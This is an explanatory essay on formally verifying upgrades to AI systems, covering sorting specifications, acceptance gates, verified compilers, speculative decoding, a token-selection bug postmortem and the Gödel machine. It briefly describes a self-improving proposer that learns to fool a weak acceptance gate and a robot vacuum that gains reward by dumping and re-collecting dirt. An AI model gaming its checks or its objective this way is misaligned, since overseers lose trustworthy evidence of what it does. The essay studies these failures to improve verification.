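# Verifying upgrades to an AI's reasoning when "better reasoning" has no formal specification

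## What verification checks and what a cognitive upgrade changes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or a check of every case, to show that a system has a precisely stated property. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel mathematically proved to meet its formal specification. A cognitive upgrade is a change to an AI system's code, procedures or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) meant to make it reason better. Verifying such an upgrade is difficult from the first step, stating the property to check, because there is no accepted formal statement of "reasons better" or "understands more".

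The problem was remote while people made all the upgrades and could take their time over each. Anthropic put the share of its merged code written by its model Claude at 80% in May 2026. Salvaggio (2026) reports this figure in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, with some scepticism about where the trend leads. AI companies have begun to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Whether an upgraded system keeps the old one's goals is a separate problem from whether it reasons better, because a system could keep its goals and reason worse, or reason better and change its goals.

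### A sorting routine and its specification

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a program of a few lines. Insertion sort takes a list of numbers and builds a new list, putting each number in its place among those already in order. The textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* defines a correct sorting routine in two parts. For every input list, the output must be sorted, so that no element is larger than the one after it. The output must also be a permutation of the input: the same elements, each as many times as before. A routine f is correct if

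for all lists l: Permutation(l, f(l)) and Sorted(f(l)).

This formula is a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of a property that a system must have. It relates inputs to outputs without prescribing a method. Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive check, that a system meets its specification. The proof that insertion sort satisfies this formula uses induction. Inserting a number into a sorted list keeps the list sorted, and it adds that number without losing any others. Applying these two facts once for each element of the input proves the two halves of the formula. The proof checker Coq confirms each step mechanically. The proof covers every possible list, which no amount of testing could do.

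A proof covers only what its specification states. If a specification for sorting requires the output to be sorted but not to be a permutation of the input, a program that always returns the empty list is provably correct, since an empty list is sorted. Similar gaps occur in real proofs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a program that sorts the values at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The theorem about it establishes that the program finishes successfully and that the output is as long as the input. It doesn't cover order, so a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. So would a program that sorts in the wrong direction, which is the example *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) uses for a condition on length alone.

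Even the full two-part formula doesn't cover running time. Insertion sort and merge sort both satisfy it, although insertion sort takes time that grows with the square of the list's length and merge sort is much faster on long lists. Software Foundations works out how much time and memory one insertion takes but doesn't prove those figures. A programmer who replaces insertion sort with merge sort makes a real improvement, but the program satisfies the same specification before and after the change.

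Deciding what belongs in the formula is validation, which means judging whether the specification states what people wanted. Russell and colleagues call this validity and put it as the question "Did I build the right system?", in contrast to "Did I build the system right?" One partial check is to define the same property in two ways. The textbook defines "sorted" once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing any two positions, and has the reader prove the definitions equivalent, so a mistake in one would probably show. The Princeton course copy of *Insertion Sort* adds the warning that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". Another partial check is whether the specification leaves any freedom. *Abstraction Functions as Types* (2025) treats a specification of an algorithm as precise enough when it allows only one behaviour. For lists of numbers, "sorted" and "permutation"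 together meet that standard, because only one output fits each input. A request for good advice or a sensible plan does not come close to determining a single output.

For a system that acts in the world, a verification theorem is also conditional. In the general form given by Russell and colleagues, behaviour satisfies requirements ψ if the environment satisfies assumptions φ. The assumptions may be false, or the requirements may be wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible, rather than to keep the floor clean, can dump out its container and clean up the same dirt again and again.

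### Old system, new system, gate

Verifying an upgrade means comparing two systems. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for this, in which p is the old system and q is the proposed new one, each a complete executable package of weights and code. J(p) is the true score of p, the quality we actually care about. The new system is an improvement if J(q) > J(p), but there may be no way to compute J, since it may depend on what the system does on every input and over any length of time.

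The gate, V(p,q), is the procedure that decides whether to accept the upgrade: 1 for yes, 0 for no. An automatic gate always has to finish with an answer. In practice it might be a set of regression tests, a second model that reviews the change, or a benchmark with a timeout. A gate is sound if it never accepts an upgrade that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. Most working gates consult a proxy, a computable measure that stands in for J, and a gate can be sound and complete for the proxy without being either for J. (In full generality no automatic gate is both for J, for reasons that go back to undecidability.)

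*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) presents a self-improvement loop with a gate that obeys five fixed rules, one of which is that the improver cannot edit its own acceptance criteria. An exhaustive check of all 72 inputs the gate can receive proves that it applies these rules as written. The check does not establish whether a candidate that passes the gate reasons any better. In one run on a small model, the loop raised accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%, but this gain was measured, not proved.

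How much a proof can cover also depends on which part of the system changes. Some upgrades alter the surrounding code that calls the model, stores its notes, runs its tools and checks its output. This is ordinary software, and the methods used to verify a sorting routine apply to it.

An upgrade to a model's weights is hard to verify. In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) retrained an image classifier after changing two settings in its training recipe. Over 30 paired training runs, its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled pictures, rose from 56.05% to 61.56%. A person can read the two changed numbers, but everything that made the classifier better is in the retrained weights. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small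 model of a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The usual shortcut is to treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, but this makes the conclusions irrelevant to the system that actually runs.

An upgrade can also leave the code and weights unchanged and use more computation, by letting the system reason for longer or make several attempts and keep the best. The thesis *Towards Smarter and Safer Self Improving AI* studies such methods for image generation as trade-offs between accuracy, quality and the amount of computation. The change is easy to describe, since it only increases the computation budget, but its effect on the answers still depends on the weights. It also makes any promise about speed harder to keep.

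### Long chains of changes

A single upgrade with a small chance of being a mistake may be a good bet, but the risk accumulates over a long series of upgrades. If each change is 99.9% reliable and failures are independent, the chance that 1,000 changes in a row all succeed is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. After 10,000 changes it is below one in 20,000. This is the main reason to require proof when a system will modify itself many times. If the axioms are true of the machine and the checker is sound, a proved property does not add a new chance of failure at each step. An extreme version of this approach is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

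That calculation depends heavily on the failures being independent. With the same 99.9% per step, the chance of a clean run could be as high as 99.9% if the failures all occur in the same runs, or as low as zero if no two ever occur in the same run. There is little reason to expect independence when the system proposing changes can learn from the gate's decisions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves that, for one class of gates with acceptance thresholds set too low, a proposer that sees only the earlier decisions can cause a false acceptance with probability approaching one.

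The obvious objection to requiring proof is that it narrows the search. All optimisation generates candidates and tests them, and a rule that discards every candidate without a proof discards good ones along with bad. For example, a proof that a chess position contains no mate in three does not help find the mate in four, which a looser search might have found. Similarly, there was no proof that the classifier of Wu and colleagues had improved, so a rule requiring one would have kept the 56% version. They call such proofs unattainable for noisy, high-dimensional learning systems, and the objection seems to me hard to answer for upgrades to weights.

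Another way to control risk over a long chain of changes is to fix a total tolerance for error and divide it among the rounds, as Wu and colleagues do. A 10% chance of ever accepting a harmful change, split evenly over 1,000 rounds, allows a 0.01% chance per round. Under the standard bound they use (Hoeffding's inequality), the number of test runs needed for a given margin grows only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks, so each decision takes about four times as many runs as a single decision at 10% would, which is practical. But the guarantee concerns the average of the measured differences, which is only the proxy, and it requires test results that the proposer has not already adapted to.

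A more abstract version drops the per-round budget. It assigns the system a quality level between 0 and 1, where 0 means permanent failure, and accepts only changes that do not lower the expected level. If the system starts at 0.95, its expected level stays at 0.95 or above. Because the level never exceeds 1, the chance that it is above zero is at least as large as the expected level. The system therefore has at most a 5% chance of having failed by any later date, however many changes are made. But someone would still have to define the quality level and show that no change lowers it in expectation, which is the same gap as the missing J.

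The case for proof is strongest where a mistake would corrupt every later decision, as an error in the gate would. It is weaker for changes that the next round can undo.

### An assistant with four promises

Suppose the developer of an assistant that answers questions, does arithmetic and draws up plans wants to replace the current version, p, with a new version, q. The developer promises that q will still do exact arithmetic, stay within a time limit, answer faster than p and plan better than p. For each promise, we can ask whether anyone can write it as a formula.

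| Promise | Formula | What the formula leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic stays exact | for all integers a and b: add_q(a, b) = a + b, and likewise for the other operations | whether the assistant uses the routine when a question calls for it |
| Stays within a time limit | for all inputs x: steps_q(x) ≤ T | how long a step takes on the actual hardware |
| Answers faster | average of steps_q(x) < average of steps_p(x) over a stated set of requests | whether those requests are typical, and whether the answers are any good |
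| Plans better | J(q) > J(p) | what J is |

The last line looks like a formula, but its central symbol, J, is undefined. One could define J as the number of steps in the plan, its cost, or the share of plans that users carry out to the end. A prover could work with any of these definitions, but a planner can improve on each measure while getting worse at planning. For example, the shortest itinerary may leave no time to change trains. Better proof technology doesn't solve this problem, because what is missing is a specification.

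Exact arithmetic can run into a different obstacle: it has a formal specification, but proving that the system meets it may be infeasible. If a calculator routine does the sums, the proof is routine. If the developer removes the calculator and trains the model to add in its weights, the specification stays the same, but a proof would have to reason about billions of rounded numbers. Language models are getting better at proofs about ordinary code. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that their success rate at verifying existing programs in the language Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in a little over a year, though the later figure counts a program as solved if any of several models succeeded. As such tools improve, upgrades confined to code become easier to verify, but it is unclear how far the same will happen for weights.

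The "answers faster" formula in the table shows the remaining obstacle, which is that a proof can be valid for the wrong specification. An assistant that instantly replied "I don't know" to everything would satisfy the formula. The fix is to require good answers as well, which is easy to specify for sums, but for plans we still lack a definition of a good answer. Other errors are harder to spot. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a specification should have required pairs of numbers with no common factor, but it required only that the two not both be even, so it allowed 3 and 6. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of programs that had passed verification and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their originals. The proof checker was correct to accept these programs because they met their specifications as written, so finding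 the faults took a reader who knew the intended behaviour.

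## What can be specified: preserved answers, exact arithmetic and bounded resources

Nobody has a formula for a good plan, but some upgrades don't need one. If the new version of a system gives exactly the same answers as the old version, its answers are worth exactly as much as before, whatever that was. The property is called functional equivalence:

for all inputs x: q(x) = p(x).

It is a relational property, meaning that it holds between two systems, and its definition does not include J. A developer who proves this property can switch to a faster or cheaper version without defining quality. Programmers depend on something similar whenever they run a compiler, and compiler researchers have developed the idea furthest.

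### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write into instructions that a processor runs. A compiler C is correct if, for every source program s and every input i,

run(C(s), i) = run(s, i).

Both sides have an exact meaning because formal semantics defines what each construct of a programming language does. The formula doesn't restrict the output's speed or size, so compiler writers are free to invent optimisations.

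A compiler can compile itself if it is written in the language it compiles. CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the language ML, is the best-known verified compiler that does this. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, cannot compile itself because its developers wrote it in the language of the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq).

Suppose that S is the source code of a compiler, that someone has proved S correct in the sense above, and that C₀ is a correct compiler that already runs. Compiling S with C₀ gives C₁, compiling S with C₁ gives C₂, and so on. Correctness carries through by induction:

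1. C₀ is correct.
2. If Cₙ is correct, then its output Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ(S) behaves exactly as S does. S is a correct compiler, so Cₙ₊₁ is one too.

One theorem therefore covers a thousand rounds as well as one, so the risk does not build up as it does over a series of unproved changes.

The induction shows that C₁ is correct only if the starting compiler, C₀, is correct. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to one particular program and builds the same behavior into every new copy of itself. Once that compiler is installed, its author can restore the original source code, and no source file will contain evidence of the backdoor. CakeML's developers dealt with this problem by running the first compilation inside the proof checker, so that the theorem applies to the machine code itself.

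Self-compilation alone soon stops producing gains. If the compiler always gives the same output for the same source, then C₁ and C₂ compute the same function, since both behave as S does. Compiling S with either one gives the same program, so C₃ is identical to C₂ and later rounds change nothing. Further progress requires a new S with its own proof, or a compiler that searches for better output. A 2026 proposal from the compiler-verification field challenges researchers to build a verified compiler that compiles itself and searches large spaces of candidate programs in parallel, as a test bed for recursive self-improvement. If the search has a fixed time limit, a faster compiler can examine more candidates in the next round, so gains could continue under the same specification.

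Some program optimizations can already be proved to preserve answers. CryptOpt, a tool for cryptographic code, makes random changes to a program, times each variant on real hardware and keeps the fastest. A separate checker then proves that the selected program computes the same mathematical function as the original. No checker can settle equivalence for every pair of programs, so the designers built this one around the kinds of change that the search makes. The checker itself has a proof of correctness, so nobody has to trust the search.

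Language models can propose changes in place of random ones. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had AI agents write the fastest possible program for a children's counting game that replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz" and multiples of 5 with "Buzz". The agents produced 1,053 lines of assembly code and a theorem, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that specifies every byte the program prints. The program's slowest run reached 334 gigabytes per second, faster than the best recorded run of a human-written program on the same machine. This speed was measured, not proved. The agents could rewrite the program in any way, as long as they proved that its output was still correct. The method suits this task because a few lines completely define the correct output.

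### Speculative decoding

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far, so it can usually give different answers to the same prompt. Two such models are equivalent if every possible text has the same probability under both.

Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up a language model without changing its output distribution. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens. The large model then computes its own probabilities for all the proposed positions in one pass. This takes little longer than producing a single token, because much of the time is spent moving the weights through memory. A random test determines which proposed tokens to keep.

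Let p(x) be the probability that the large model gives to token x at some position, and d(x) the probability that the draft model gives it. (The technical literature usually writes q for the draft model, but here q is the upgraded system as a whole.) The procedure at each position is:

1. Draw a token x from d.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, p(x)/d(x)).
3. If it fails, draw a replacement from the distribution r(x) = max(0, p(x) − d(x)) / R, where R is the sum of max(0, p(y) − d(y)) over all tokens y.

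The draft model proposes some tokens more often than the large model would, and step 2 rejects just enough of them. Step 3 then gives the lost probability to the tokens that the draft model proposed too rarely.

The proof takes a few lines. The probability that the procedure proposes x and accepts it is

d(x) · min(1, p(x)/d(x)) = min(d(x), p(x)).

The probability of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of min(d(y), p(y)) over all tokens. Since the p(y) add up to 1, this equals the sum of p(y) − min(d(y), p(y)), which is R. So the probability of rejecting the proposal and then drawing x as the replacement is R · r(x) = max(0, p(x) − d(x)). Adding the two routes to x gives

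min(d(x), p(x)) + max(0, p(x) − d(x)) = p(x).

For example, suppose the large model gives "train" a probability of 0.6 and "bus" 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. When the draft model proposes "train", the procedure accepts it three times out of four, which gives "train" a total probability of 0.6. It always accepts "bus", which contributes 0.2. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it rejects "train" and replaces it with "bus", which brings "bus" to 0.4.

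After a rejection, the system throws away the rest of the draft and starts again from the replacement. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the large model's distribution. Each token therefore has the right distribution given the tokens before it, and by induction so does the whole text.

The gain in speed depends on how closely the models agree, because the chance of accepting a drafted token is the sum of min(d(x), p(x)) over all tokens x. If each drafted token independently has an 80% chance of acceptance, drafts of four tokens yield an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. A poor draft model slows the system but cannot change the distribution of its text.

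The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it covers models whose weights nobody understands. The developer can retrain the draft model without needing a new proof.

### A fault in token selection

The proof for speculative decoding treats probabilities as exact numbers and assumes the machine carries out each step as written. Real systems round their numbers and divide the work among many chips, and mistakes there can go unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that made its model Claude give worse answers in August and September 2025.

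One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. A second fault occasionally gave high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question.

The third was in the selection of tokens, for which there is a simple specification. Before drawing a token, a system may discard unlikely candidates and keep only the k most probable. The set K that it keeps should have k members, and

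for all a in K and all b not in K: p(a) ≥ p(b).

Anthropic used an approximate version of this operation because it was faster. The approximation was supposed to make errors only among the least likely candidates, so it clearly still had to keep the most likely token in K every time. In some configurations it dropped that token.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. Engineers traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also masked a deeper bug in the approximate operation and the underlying compiler. That bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

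Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a rare fault barely changes an average score. By contrast, a single dropped token violates the formula. But a proof would have had to cover the compiler and a sorting procedure spread over tens of chips, and even a simple check added to the running program might have changed the bug's behaviour. Anthropic switched to the exact operation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

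Companies can also prove facts about individual runs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that clients can verify which model answered a prompt, at an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

### Bounds on time and memory

Limits on resources are as easy to write down as equivalence. For inputs up to some size N, with a time limit T and a memory limit M:

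- Time: for all x with |x| ≤ N: steps_q(x) ≤ T
- Memory: for all x with |x| ≤ N and every step t: memory_q(x, t) ≤ M
- Memory safety: for all x and t, if q reads or writes address a at step t, then a belongs to memory that q has been given and has not yet released

These bounds can make it possible to prove that a change is an improvement, such as replacing insertion sort with merge sort. Insertion sort can need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to sort n numbers, while merge sort never needs more than n⌈log₂ n⌉. For 1,000 numbers, that is 499,500 comparisons against at most 10,000. If the specification limits sorting a list of that length to 10,000 comparisons, merge sort meets it and insertion sort doesn't. "Better" has a formal definition in this narrow case because both programs give the same answers and differ only in the resources they use.

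Time limits for a language model can also be proved without knowing its weights. In a standard model, one pass performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever the numbers are, so the work per token depends on the length of the text and not on its content. If ordinary code around the model stops it after a fixed number of tokens, the total work is bounded, though the limit may cut off an answer halfway.

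Memory safety matters because attackers often take over programs by exploiting violations of it. In the largest effort to prove memory safety so far, announced in October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification of a single project had historically taken years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

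The researchers took their specifications from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test contains a small program that passes the input to the library being tested. Fuzzing can show that this program did not crash on the inputs tried. The researchers turned that into a specification that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof about the compiled machine code, and Rocq checked it.

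EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 test programs and rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs with all their code in one file, running with a fixed amount of memory on a formal model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, and they do not cover library functions that none of the test programs call.

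The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OpenNET adds that the formal model doesn't cover problems with multiple threads, dynamically linked code or faulty hardware.

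A program can satisfy all these properties and still be wrong. A decompression library that always returned the wrong file would pass as long as it didn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and observes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Someone must make those rules explicit before anyone can prove that a program has no such bugs.

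People have already specified how some software should behave. The same project proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. It also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. Because the standard Python interpreter, CPython, is an ordinary program and not a mathematical definition, the researchers checked the formal account by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET describes the roughly 850 disagreements as known edge cases. The evidence that the new interpreter matches CPython, which is what most users would care about, therefore comes from testing.

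Proofs of this size require people to trust a smaller body of definitions. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, so a person needs to read about one line for every 250 that a machine can check. But 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully, and an error in them could undermine the whole proof.

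Such errors do occur. An MIT team that verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal definition of the RISC-V processor that the proofs relied on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports a similar problem with a verified version of zlib. A total of 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified application code but exposed a bug in the Lean runtime, supporting software that the program needs to run and that the proofs did not cover.

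Researchers can shrink the unproved layer by verifying machine code directly, as the Anthropic project did, so that the proof no longer depends on the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) extends this approach to the x86 processors found in most servers, with a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish. An AI developer could use the same methods on the code around a model, such as its tools, its memory and the gate that accepts upgrades.

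### Arithmetic in code and in weights

The proof that a calculator routine adds correctly is short. The routine works from right to left, as children learn to do on paper, adding one column at a time and carrying a 1 when the total reaches 10. After k columns,

(digits written so far) + carry × 10ᵏ = (last k digits of a) + (last k digits of b).

This equation holds at the start, when both sides are zero, and each column preserves it. After the last column it gives the full sum. The proof covers numbers of any length.

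If a model has learned addition in its weights, its code contains no carry step to reason about. Testing every case is infeasible even for modest inputs, since there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. The researchers trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), each with a single layer, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task is as fully specified as addition. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

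The theorems they wanted have the form

average over all inputs x of [1 if M(x) is correct, 0 if not] ≥ b,

where M is the trained network and b is a proved lower bound on its accuracy. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so it is possible to run the network on all of them. That gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list multiplies the count of inputs by 64.

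To find a shorter proof, the researchers looked at how the networks solved the task. A transformer gives each number in the list a weight, called attention, and combines information from the numbers according to those weights. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest number dominated, and the networks copied it to the output.

The researchers used this structure to prove that if a network of this kind answers correctly on certain simple lists, containing at most three different numbers, then it also answers correctly on the more varied lists that mix them. Checking only the simple lists reduces the work from the order of 64⁴ cases to the order of 64³. Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume that whatever the approximations leave out causes the largest possible error.

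| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple lists | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points below the true accuracy. The shortest proof is 16 times shorter than the middle one, but the accuracy it guarantees is far below the true accuracy.

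Worst-case assumptions weaken proofs about neural networks. A network contains many small irregularities that follow no pattern anyone can describe, and in practice they mostly cancel out. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to assume that they all add up in the most harmful direction. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention mechanism separately, each error was small, but the combined bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem is likely to get worse in networks with many layers. They suggest settling for arguments about typical rather than worst-case behaviour, though such arguments would not be proofs in the strict sense.

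The method is even less useful for comparing two systems. To prove that a new network is more accurate than an old one, a developer needs a lower bound on the new network's accuracy that is higher than an upper bound on the old network's. Suppose the old network is right 97% of the time and the new one 99.9%. Even if the developer knows the old figure exactly, a proof that the new network is at least 95% accurate doesn't establish an improvement.

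A bound on average accuracy is also weaker than a guarantee of exact arithmetic, which is the standard for a calculator. An average accuracy of 99.92% over 17 million lists means more than 13,000 wrong answers, and the bound does not identify them.

Later work has developed compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, in which a verifier program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation of how the network works, and returns a guaranteed bound on the network's performance. The paper points out that a good explanation should give a bound that is tight and takes little computation, so the bound serves as a score for the explanation. This is useful to interpretability researchers, but it doesn't bring proofs about large language models much closer. Gross and Agrawal also worked on the 2026 project on open-source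 libraries, which applied AI-written proofs on a huge scale to compiled code, not to weights.

### When the answers ought to change

We can prove that a new system q is equivalent to an old system p without defining quality, but only because equivalence forbids any change in the answers. If q(x) = p(x) for every x, then J(q) = J(p) for every measure J that depends on the answers alone. If the old system gets a question wrong, an equivalent system must get it wrong too. The new system can therefore improve on the old one only by using less time, memory, energy or money.

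A developer who cuts the cost of each token by two-thirds can let the system reason for three times as long at the same price, which can improve its answers. The equivalence proof shows that the cost reduction preserves the system's answers, but it doesn't cover the longer reasoning, which changes them.

It is possible to relax equivalence so that it applies only to a set A of inputs:

for all x in A: q(x) = p(x).

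The new system must give the same answers as the old one on a set of inputs A, and may give different answers elsewhere. This works well if A is a list of sums that the old system gets right. If the systems produce plans, A would have to contain the requests that the old system handled well, and choosing those takes the same judgement of quality that requiring equivalence was supposed to avoid.

Another option allows any change that doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one:

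for all x: if p(x) is correct, then q(x) is correct.

If q also correctly answers some question that p got wrong, q counts as an improvement on p. This is a good definition, but it needs a formal test of correctness, which exists for sums, sorted lists and mathematical proofs. In such areas, checking a certificate for each answer may be easier than proving anything about the system that produced it.

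A second weakness is that equivalence preserves only the behaviour that the formula covers. Speculative decoding leaves the probability of every text unchanged, but it changes when the tokens arrive. Predictable passages come in long bursts because the large model accepts most of the draft, and surprising ones come a token or two at a time. If a chat service sends tokens as soon as they are ready, someone watching the encrypted traffic could learn something about the text from the timing. The upgraded system may therefore leak information that the old one did not, even though the theorem still holds.

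Computer security has a standard requirement for such cases, called noninterference. It says that if two situations differ only in their secrets, an outside observer must see the same thing in both:

for all s and s′: if public(s) = public(s′), then observed(s) = observed(s′).

Deciding what to include in "observed" is difficult. A mail server may give an employee the same list of messages whatever is in the boss's inbox, but take longer when that inbox is full. Adding the total response time to the formula rules out that leak. A spy running a program on the same machine might still learn something from the order in which the server writes to memory. Each of these channels is easy to add to a specification once someone has thought of it.

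Choices that a specification leaves free can leak information too. If the mail server may list messages in any order, it may choose an order that depends on another user's secrets. The problem is severe for compilers, because one source program has many correct translations and optimisation depends on the freedom to choose among them. One remedy is to require each run of the compiler to settle on a single fixed behaviour that depends only on public information. The compiler can still choose among many translations, but its choice can no longer reveal a secret. This remedy does not cover properties that nobody thought to protect, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

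### The assistant again

The developer who promised exact arithmetic, a time limit, faster answers and better plans can keep much of that promise by splitting the upgrade into two parts.

A developer can speed up answers with speculative decoding, keeping the old model as the large model that checks a smaller model's drafts. Requiring the distribution of answers to stay the same as well as requiring speed rules out an assistant that instantly replies "I don't know", without anyone having to define a good answer. The developer can prove that the distribution is unchanged, apart from rounding, and then measure the speed on real requests.

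The time limit needs a new proof, because speculative decoding is faster on average but slower in the worst case. If the large model rejects the first token of every draft, each of its passes produces only one token and the drafting is wasted. For a limit of N tokens with four drafted at a time, the assistant could need N passes of the large model and 4N of the small one. The developer has to set T high enough to cover this, or have the assistant stop drafting when too many drafted tokens are rejected.

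For arithmetic, the developer should keep the calculator routine rather than train the model to replace it. Ordinary code can recognise requests that contain only numbers and operators, such as "417 × 23", and send them straight to the calculator. The developer can then prove that the whole assistant answers these requests exactly. The proof doesn't cover a question such as how three friends should split a bill when one of them didn't drink, because the model has to work out which sum to do, and there is no specification for that.

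Better plans require changed answers, and probably changed weights, so proving equivalence doesn't help. The developer can still specify some necessary conditions, for example that no two appointments overlap, that the costs add up to the stated total and that every change of trains allows at least ten minutes. Code can check these for each plan before the user sees it. A plan could pass every check and still be a bad one, for example if it schedules four museums in one day for a family with small children.

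## Better as higher expected utility

An equivalence proof cannot justify an upgrade that should change a planner's plans, so someone has to define what makes the new plans better. The standard definition in decision theory assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and a probability to each way the world might be. One system is better than another if it achieves a higher probability-weighted average utility. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, turned this definition into a full design for a self-improving machine.

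### How the Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

The Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world in an ordinary and probably mediocre way, and the other searches for these proofs.

The machine's goal is a utility function. The typical one is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T), given s and Env ].

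Here s is the complete state of the machine, including its programs, and Env is the state of its environment. The reward at step t is r(t), and T is the machine's final step. The probability distribution μ covers the environment's possible reactions, and E_μ is the average under μ. A designer who cares about the worst case, or about reward per hour, can use a different formula.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms that the designer writes into the initial software:

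- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Initial-state axioms describe what the memory contains at the first step, including the proof searcher's own code. This is not circular, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.
- Reward axioms give the value of each kind of input and the cost of each computation and action.
- Environment axioms state what the designer knows about how the world responds, for example that μ belongs to some set M of distributions.
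- Utility axioms contain the formula for u. Standard axioms of arithmetic and probability complete the list.

The searcher tries programs that write proofs. Each program w has a prior probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In round i, the searcher runs every program with P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ, for at most 2ⁱ · P(w) steps. If some program w can find a proof in f steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of f/P(w) steps to find one. The theory leaves out constant factors such as 1/P(w), but they can be enormous. For a 100-bit program with P(w) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, dividing by P(w) multiplies the time by about 10³⁰. A Gödel machine could avoid some of this slowdown by proving that it should replace the searcher with a faster one.

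The search succeeds when it proves a "target theorem" about a candidate program:

u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(leave the software as it is at time t₁).

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. The machine then runs the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. In the notation for upgrades, the criterion is J(q) > J(p), with J defined as u.

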